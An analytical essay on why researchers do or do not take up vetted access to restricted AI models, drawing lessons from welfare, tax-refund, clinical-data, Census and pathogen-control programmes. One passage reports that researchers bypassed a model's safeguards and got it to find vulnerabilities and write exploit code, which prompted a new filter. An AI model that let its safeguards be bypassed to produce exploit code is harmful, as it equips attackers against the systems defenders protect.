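To test that, Homonoff and Somerville used the timing of the interview that every family must complete to stay in the programme. The deadline is the end of the month in which the family's certification runs out. The office assigns the first interview date, which can be early or late in that month. A family that misses a late interview has less time to arrange another. If every family that failed to recertify had become ineligible, the interview date would make no difference to how many failed.

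Later interview dates reduced successful recertification by 22 percent, for example from 45 families in 100 to about 35. Families that failed because of a late date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Many soon re-enrolled, but a quarter stayed out for more than a year. The families that lost their benefits this way were as needy as the average participant, so the losses were not concentrated among people who could easily manage without help.

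OpenAI's rules for individuals create a similar risk. A user who turns off the required security setting, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose approval. To regain access after correcting the problem, the user has to verify their identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of success.

OpenAI has also removed access because of its own mistake. It says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and asked those users to verify again, but said it would judge them under its current requirements and might not approve them. OpenAI has not said how many people this affected, and it is unclear whether the fault had let in people who should not have passed. Eligible users who lost access were in much the same position as the San Francisco families, except that the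 government was obliged to pay families who reapplied and qualified.

Anthropic could repeat the San Francisco test when its new security requirements for Defense Access take effect on December 15. It would send reminders to a random half of users now and to the other half a few days before the deadline. If more people in the second group lost access, some of the losses would be due to short notice rather than to people no longer wanting the programme.

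### The interruption of June 2026

Governments can also cut off access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, a US export control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

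Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other developers, could do the same. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

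Vetting shortened the interruption for some users but protected no one from the initial shutdown. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". These US organisations had been without it for 14 days, while public users were without Fable for 19. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's other members, some of them abroad.

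Moving to OpenAI's newest model would not have solved the problem. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to customers the administration approved. OpenAI called this temporary and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". For a short time, a researcher's access to either company's newest models depended on the government's approval as well as the developer's.

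The episode also made the public model less useful for defence. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its order. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, experts feared that developers would remove capabilities that defenders relied on. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but acknowledged that it would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some people who could do their work with Fable in early June may therefore have needed vetted access in July. Such an increase in the number of people who needed access could have lowered the take-up rate that summer, even if nobody had become less willing to apply.

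### Building work around access that may disappear

A researcher who asks a model an occasional question loses little if access ends. A team that connects the model to its testing tools, writes procedures for it and trains staff can lose more, because it has to do all of that work before the model saves it any time.

Suppose the setup takes 40 hours and the model then saves 5 hours a month. Over a year of uninterrupted use, the team saves 60 hours, for a net gain of 20 hours. The table shows what happens if the team has a constant chance of permanently losing access at the end of each month.

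| Monthly chance of losing access | Expected months of use in the first year | Expected net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 20 hours |
| 5% | 9.2 | 6 hours |
| 10% | 7.2 | −4 hours |

At 10 percent, the team should not build the system, although it might still use the model for single tasks that need no setup. The programme would then have the same number of approvals but less regular use. A temporary outage matters less in itself, because 19 days is about 5 percent of a year and this team would lose about 3 hours. The outage would have a larger effect if it persuaded the team that access might end for good.

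There is little direct evidence that researchers hold back because they fear losing access. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a promising development workflow that stopped when Fable disappeared, because Anthropic's older Opus models were much less accurate at it. This account comes from one person using a public model, so the same worry could discourage people from relying on any hosted model, restricted or not. Vetted users also have to worry about new security deadlines, repeated identity checks and verification errors.

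A developer could reduce the risk by promising not to withdraw access for a fixed period except for suspected misuse. In the example, eight months of guaranteed access would let the team recover its 40 hours. The developer could keep that promise when it changes its own requirements, but not if the government ordered another shutdown.

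## Take-up among firms, scientists and other professionals

Security researchers and biologists are usually better educated than welfare claimants, and many have an employer that can help with paperwork. They might therefore take up restricted AI capabilities more readily than poor households claim benefits. Closer comparisons are companies that qualify for tax refunds, scientists who want confidential data and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Many of them also don't claim what they could get. But the rules on pathogens seem to have raised the cost of research more than they reduced the number of researchers.

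### Companies that leave tax refunds unclaimed

Until a reform in 2017, a US company that made a loss could deduct it from profits it had already paid tax on, usually in the previous two years, and get an immediate refund. Or it could keep the loss and deduct it from future profits. For a company taxed at 35 percent, a $100 loss would bring a refund of $35 today. If the company instead kept the loss and could not use it for two years, the same tax saving would be worth $35 / 1.07² = $30.57 today, assuming it discounts future money at 7 percent a year.

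In *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, Zwick (2021) examined US corporate tax returns from 1998 to 2011 and found 1.24 million cases in which a company could have claimed a refund of at least $1,000. Companies claimed the refund in 37 percent of these cases, but they received 52 percent of the available money ($187 billion of $357 billion) because they claimed large refunds more often than small ones.

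The denominator of the take-up rate is more reliable here than in most studies of benefits. Tax records show what each company paid in earlier years, so Zwick could calculate the refund it was due. His calculations closely matched the amounts that companies did claim.

To get the refund, a company had to file a special form, which essentially meant redoing its earlier tax returns. Zwick puts the cost of filing at between $40 and $3,000 for most small and medium-sized companies, while the median refund was about $5,700. But a company that didn't claim could still deduct the loss later, so it gave up only the difference in value between the refund and the later deduction. This was most often around 10 percent of the refund, or $570 on the median one. Some companies therefore had good reason not to claim, and a researcher with a good alternative model may similarly have good reason not to apply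 for restricted access.

This explains only part of the low take-up. Zwick followed companies' profits for ten years after they made losses between 1998 and 2002, and found that the refund was worth more than waiting in 79 percent of cases. Many companies that waited gave up more than 30 percent of the refund's value, often because they failed or took years to return to profit. Larger companies did not claim about one in four refunds of over $100,000.

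| Companies, ranked by sales | Average refund available | Share claimed, 1998–2011 | Share unclaimed when claiming was better than waiting, 1998–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 10% | $4,900 | 31% | 65% |
| 81st to 90th percentile | $65,000 | 44% | About 25% |
| Largest 2% | $12.1 million | 46% | 43% |

The largest companies missed more worthwhile refunds than companies around the 90th percentile of size, which a fixed cost of filing alone would not explain. Zwick thinks the reasons differ by size. Many small companies probably didn't know about the refund. In a sample of companies of all sizes, only 30 percent of those that didn't claim had ticked the tax-return box that formally waives the refund. Large companies have tax departments, but a refund could interact badly with other parts of their tax bill or lead the authorities to look at old returns. The evidence for the explanation about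 large companies is weaker and comes partly from remarks in companies' financial statements.

Expertise therefore seems to remove some obstacles but not others. A security researcher who works alone may not know which tier to request. A bank's security team probably does, but its lawyers may object to the developer keeping the bank's data.

The refund was in some ways easier to get than AI access, because no reviewer had to decide whether the company was trustworthy and the company didn't have to learn a new tool to benefit from it. But the refund was also easier to miss. Nothing in a company's daily work reminded it of the refund, whereas researchers are regularly reminded of AI access if safeguards keep blocking their work.

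### Nearly every company had a tax preparer

In 2011, 96 percent of US corporations paid an outside preparer to file their taxes. Take-up was still only 37 percent, so having a professional to do the paperwork was not enough to make it high.

The choice of preparer affected take-up. Zwick compared claims by the same company before and after it changed preparers. Certified public accountants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim the refund than preparers with no licence. Preparers whose other clients were large also claimed more often. Switching from a preparer who ranked low on every measure of sophistication to one who ranked high raised take-up by about 13.5 percentage points.

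The preparers themselves probably caused most of the difference in refund claims. A company might hire a better accountant because it has just hired a better manager, who would have claimed the refund anyway, so Zwick looked at about 4,900 cases in which the previous preparer had died or moved at least 75 miles away. The effects in these cases were almost as large as in the full sample.

Preparers had little to gain from making a claim for a client. US rules generally prohibit them from taking a share of the client's refund, so they charge by the hour or by the form. Some may also have feared that a claim would lead to an audit. Clients who didn't understand the tax code could not tell whether their preparer had made the right choice. Similarly, a researcher who doesn't know an AI programme's rules may not notice that an administrator has requested the wrong tier.

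### Clinical trials that nobody requested

Several drug companies let outside scientists apply for patient records from their clinical trials. The scientists submit a research proposal through an online platform, an independent board reviews it, and the scientists then sign an agreement on how they will use the data. This is fairly close to applying for AI access through an institution, though the main danger with trial data is a breach of patients' privacy.

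A team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute studied three of these platforms from launch (2013 at the earliest) to the end of 2015. According to Clinical Research News' *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (2016), the platforms offered data from 3,255 trials, but researchers had requested data from only 505 (15.5 percent).

The 15.5 percent figure is the share of trials that somebody requested, not a take-up rate, which would be the share of eligible researchers who applied. The platforms received 234 proposals. Assuming each came from a different team, take-up was 94 percent if 250 teams could have used such data, and less than 1 percent if 25,000 could have. The share of trials requested is 15.5 percent in both cases. That share would also fall if the platforms added 1,000 old trials that nobody requested, even if researchers were as willing to apply as before.

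A comparable figure for an AI programme would be the share of a model's restricted capabilities that anyone had used. Approved researchers might use the model for only a few kinds of work, but this would not show that vetting had deterred anyone.

The number of proposals at each stage is more useful. By the end of 2015, 177 of the 234 proposals had met the initial requirements. The review boards rejected 12 of these, and 113 had a signed data agreement. The other 52 had been neither rejected nor signed. Some were probably still waiting for a decision or negotiating terms, so the final loss may have been smaller. Still, an AI developer that counted only its rejections could miss a larger number of organisations that drop out at the contract stage.

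Applied Clinical Trials' *DCRI study shows limited use open trial data platforms* reports that the Duke team blamed the limited use on a "failure to get the word out". That may be right, but the number of requests doesn't show how many scientists had never heard of the platforms and how many had no use for the data.

Yale University's YODA Project, one of the three platforms, offers some evidence on how researchers respond to a discouraging answer. Johnson & Johnson listed the trials it thought scientists would want most and invited inquiries about others. By August 2018 it had received 161 inquiries about more than 200 trials and found that it could share 124 of them. If a trial fell outside the scheme, the inquirer could still send an abstract explaining why the research mattered. According to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, only one person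 had done so. An abstract takes a scientist little work, so most of these inquirers presumably either doubted that it would succeed or didn't want the data very much. AI developers that invite rejected applicants to try again may also find that few do.

Scientists who obtain data may also never publish anything from it. BioLINCC, a US government-supported collection of trial data, received 370 requests between 2000 and 2016, and *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that 30 percent led to at least one publication. The rate understates eventual use, because people who made requests in 2015 or 2016 had had little time to publish. Publication is also a stricter test than regular use, since researchers can learn from data without publishing.

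### Restricted Census data and the journey to use it

The US Census Bureau lets economists use its detailed records on individual people and companies. To get access, an economist must write a proposal showing how the project would benefit the Bureau and why it would not expose anyone's private information, then pass a background check and swear to protect the data. For most of the programme's history, economists had to do the work in a secure data centre. Census officials review all results before the economist can take them out.

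*The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) reports that 525 of the 17,820 economists who published between 1991 and 2019, or 2.9 percent, had written a paper using these records. The share of papers that used them rose from 0.21 percent in 1991 to 1.27 percent in 2019.

The 2.9 percent is a coverage rate, because the denominator includes theorists and others who had no use for the records. If a fifth of the economists had a suitable project, the rate among that fifth would be about 15 percent. The numerator may also be too low, because it leaves out anyone who obtained access but never published.

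The records seem very valuable to the people who use them. Papers based on them were 50 percent more likely to appear in one of the top five economics journals than other papers by the same author. Economists probably save restricted data for their best ideas, so the data may not account for the whole difference. Still, few economists used the records, even though they are skilled and have a strong career incentive to do so.

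Travel was one reason. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, studied the opening of data centres around the country, which numbered 31 by 2019. They compared empirical economists whose institution gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere. A local centre increased use of the records by 116 to 118 percent of the average. If 10 in every 1,000 economists used the records in an average year, a local centre would add about 12 more. One administrator said in an interview that an hour's commute was enough to stop a researcher from applying.

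This effect appeared even though a local centre did not remove the proposal, the background check or the review of results. A burden that recurs every working day, such as travel, can apparently deter people who would put up with a demanding application. But some economists may have applied because they had learned what they could do with the data, since those near a new centre also became more likely to cite earlier research based on the records.

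Researchers use restricted AI models from their own desks, so distance is not an obstacle, and the Census figures are a poor basis for predicting how many will use the models. The closest equivalents to the commute are smaller burdens, such as replacing keys every week or switching to an approved device. The Census Bureau began offering some researchers remote access in 2019 and expanded it during the pandemic, too late to affect the papers in these studies. Comparing use before and after that change would be more relevant to AI, because it removed much of the travel but kept the vetting.

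Economists who used the records were also more established than those who didn't. In 59 percent of the papers that used them, at least one author had already published in a top-five journal, compared with 38 percent of other papers. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that distance was a bigger obstacle for researchers with fewer resources and those from less prestigious institutions, though established economists may also have had more suitable projects. An AI programme that accepts remote users could still have a similar problem if only large institutions have staff who can handle its security requirements.

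### Pathogen rules and the cost of research

US rules on dangerous pathogens are the closest match in purpose to restricted AI access, because they are meant to keep attackers away from something scientists need. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened control of a list of pathogens and toxins known as select agents. Laboratories that work with them must register and accept inspections. Everyone who needs access must provide identifying information, such as fingerprints, and pass a federal security check.

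Morse (2015) notes in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that people with some training in microbiology can isolate many of these organisms from nature. Someone who does so avoids the vetting, much as an attacker does by using an open-weight model.

Before the rules took effect, Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that they would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. Just over 400 facilities had registered at the end of 2012, according to Morse. The difference of nearly three-quarters may overstate how many institutions gave up, because the forecast may have been too high and some laboratories may have passed on samples that they no longer needed. Critics suggested that many curators destroyed their collections rather than register, but Morse found too little data to say how often this happened.

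The number of approved people has since fallen from about 13,200 at the end of 2012 to 8,902 at the end of 2024, when the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions. Rejections explain little of this fall, since in 2024 the programme barred 18 people and issued 4,210 approvals, including renewals. New institutions can face a long wait, though. Three applied that year and 12 were still waiting from earlier years, but the programme approved only seven. None of these figures gives a take-up rate, because nobody has counted the scientists who would work with select agents if the rules were lighter, and the approved people include technicians and support staff.

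A 2010 study by Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University comes closer to measuring the effect of the rules. They examined research papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the new laws. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, for comparison.

They found no sign that researchers had left in large numbers. Morse reports that the number of papers rose markedly and that new scientists entered the field even after allowing for increased funding, although many did not stay. No such influx occurred in *Klebsiella* research. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism...* (2010) adds that a few "gatekeeper" institutions did not dominate the work, although some people had predicted they would.

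Research became much more expensive, however. The last column of the table divides the cost per paper after 2002 by the cost before.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered by the rules) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

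Dias and colleagues described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But the cost per *Klebsiella* paper also rose by half, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Even these lower figures may overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The government also spent much more on the field after 2001, and some of the extra money may have gone to projects that produce few papers. Morse had co-chaired the committee that designed an earlier version of the rules, so he was not neutral, but his objections are reasonable. However, in surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select-agent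 researchers said they had spent research funds on required security upgrades.

The increase in funding also complicates the finding about researchers, because it gave scientists more reason to enter the field at the same time as the rules made the work harder. The study therefore shows that the number of users can grow under strict rules if the rewards grow too, but not how many more scientists would have entered without those rules.

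Most researchers who stayed seem to have accepted government regulation. In a later survey, 93 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these organisms, and they considered the security check the most effective part of the rules. A few prominent scientists had announced that they would leave in protest, and any who did might have answered differently.

For AI access, the study suggests that counting users could miss much of the work lost to vetting. Suppose 100 researchers each have 1,200 hours a year for security projects, and each project takes 40 hours. Without vetting, they complete 3,000 projects a year. The table compares two hypothetical access programmes.

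| Programme | Active users | Hours per project | Projects a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone but slows their work | 100 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Loses a fifth of researchers but doesn't slow the rest | 80 | 40 | 2,400 |

The first programme has a take-up rate of 100 percent but gets less done. Having to register every client service or work around mistaken refusals could slow projects like this. A developer could check for such delays by recording how long approved teams take to go from finding a flaw to confirming a fix, and whether that time changes when the developer adds a security requirement.

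Governments may soon be able to measure both effects from the start. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers for biological data that could train AI models. The vast majority of data would remain unrestricted. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment and take away only results that had passed a check. This resembles the Census arrangement but serves the same purpose as the select-agent rules. If a government adopts it, officials could record applications, approvals and the time each project takes before and after the restrictions begin. Most claims about harm from the select-agent rules were anecdotal because few people had collected such data.

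### Security vendors that use the models for clients

Security vendors are the nearest equivalent to tax preparers, because their clients can benefit from a restricted model without applying for it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme for security companies and consultancies, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. These partners can build the models into their products or use them to test a client's systems and help fix any flaws they find. The client and the partner agree on the limits of the work, but only the partner has access to the models.

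Having one vendor apply and serve many organisations could save a lot of paperwork. At 40 hours of staff time per application, as in the earlier example, 200 organisations applying separately would spend 8,000 hours. If a vendor spent 400 hours meeting stricter requirements and then served all 200, that would be two hours per client. The developer would also have one applicant to vet and monitor instead of 200.

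If 50 approved vendors had 200 clients each, they could reach up to 10,000 organisations, but a count of approvals would include only the 50 vendors. The number reached would be below 10,000 because many organisations buy from several vendors. A vendor's full customer list would also be a poor measure, because the vendor may hardly use the restricted model, or may use it only for one minor task in a product with millions of customers.

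Vendors have a stronger incentive than tax preparers to use their access, because a testing firm that finds more flaws in less time can charge more or win more contracts, while a preparer cannot take a share of the refund. But clients of both have the same difficulty judging the work. A water utility may not know whether its vendor ran the most capable model on its systems, ran a cheaper one, or only mentioned the model in its sales material. The utility could reduce this problem by asking the vendor to list the systems it tested with the model, the flaws it confirmed and the fixes it checked.

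Small organisations may benefit least. In Zwick's data, the smallest companies claimed refunds much less often than medium-sized ones, though they were almost as likely to have an outside preparer (93 percent did). This was partly because their refunds were smaller, but preparers' skill also made a difference for all but the largest companies. Small organisations could similarly end up with vendors that lack access to the best models or don't know how to use them well. Many of the partners OpenAI names are large consultancies and technology companies, which a community bank or a volunteer software project may be unable to afford. Subsidies for vendors' services could help these organisations more than credits for models they have no staff to run.

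A vendor is much less useful to researchers who need to work with the model themselves. An academic who studies new kinds of attack has to try ideas, see how the model responds and change the next request. Handing the work to a consultancy would be slow and might mean giving up the most interesting part. Vendors can therefore improve defence at many organisations without helping most of the individual researchers whom the safeguards block.

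Some of those researchers may still learn from approved colleagues. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that empirical economists published about 18 percent more papers in leading journals after a Census data centre opened at their institution. Part of the increase came from economists who did not use the restricted records but took up related topics and similar methods. Economists in departments where nobody used the records did not benefit. If security research works the same way, one approved researcher in a university department could help several others, especially if that researcher can publish the methods as well as the list of flaws.

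Vendors could also lower the number of direct applications. Once a supplier has tested a utility's systems with a restricted model, the utility gains less from having its own access. If applications from utilities fell, the developer might think its application form was putting them off. To check whether vendors were the reason, it could ask its partners each month how many organisations they had used the restricted models for, and ask organisations that abandoned an application whether a vendor already did the work for them.
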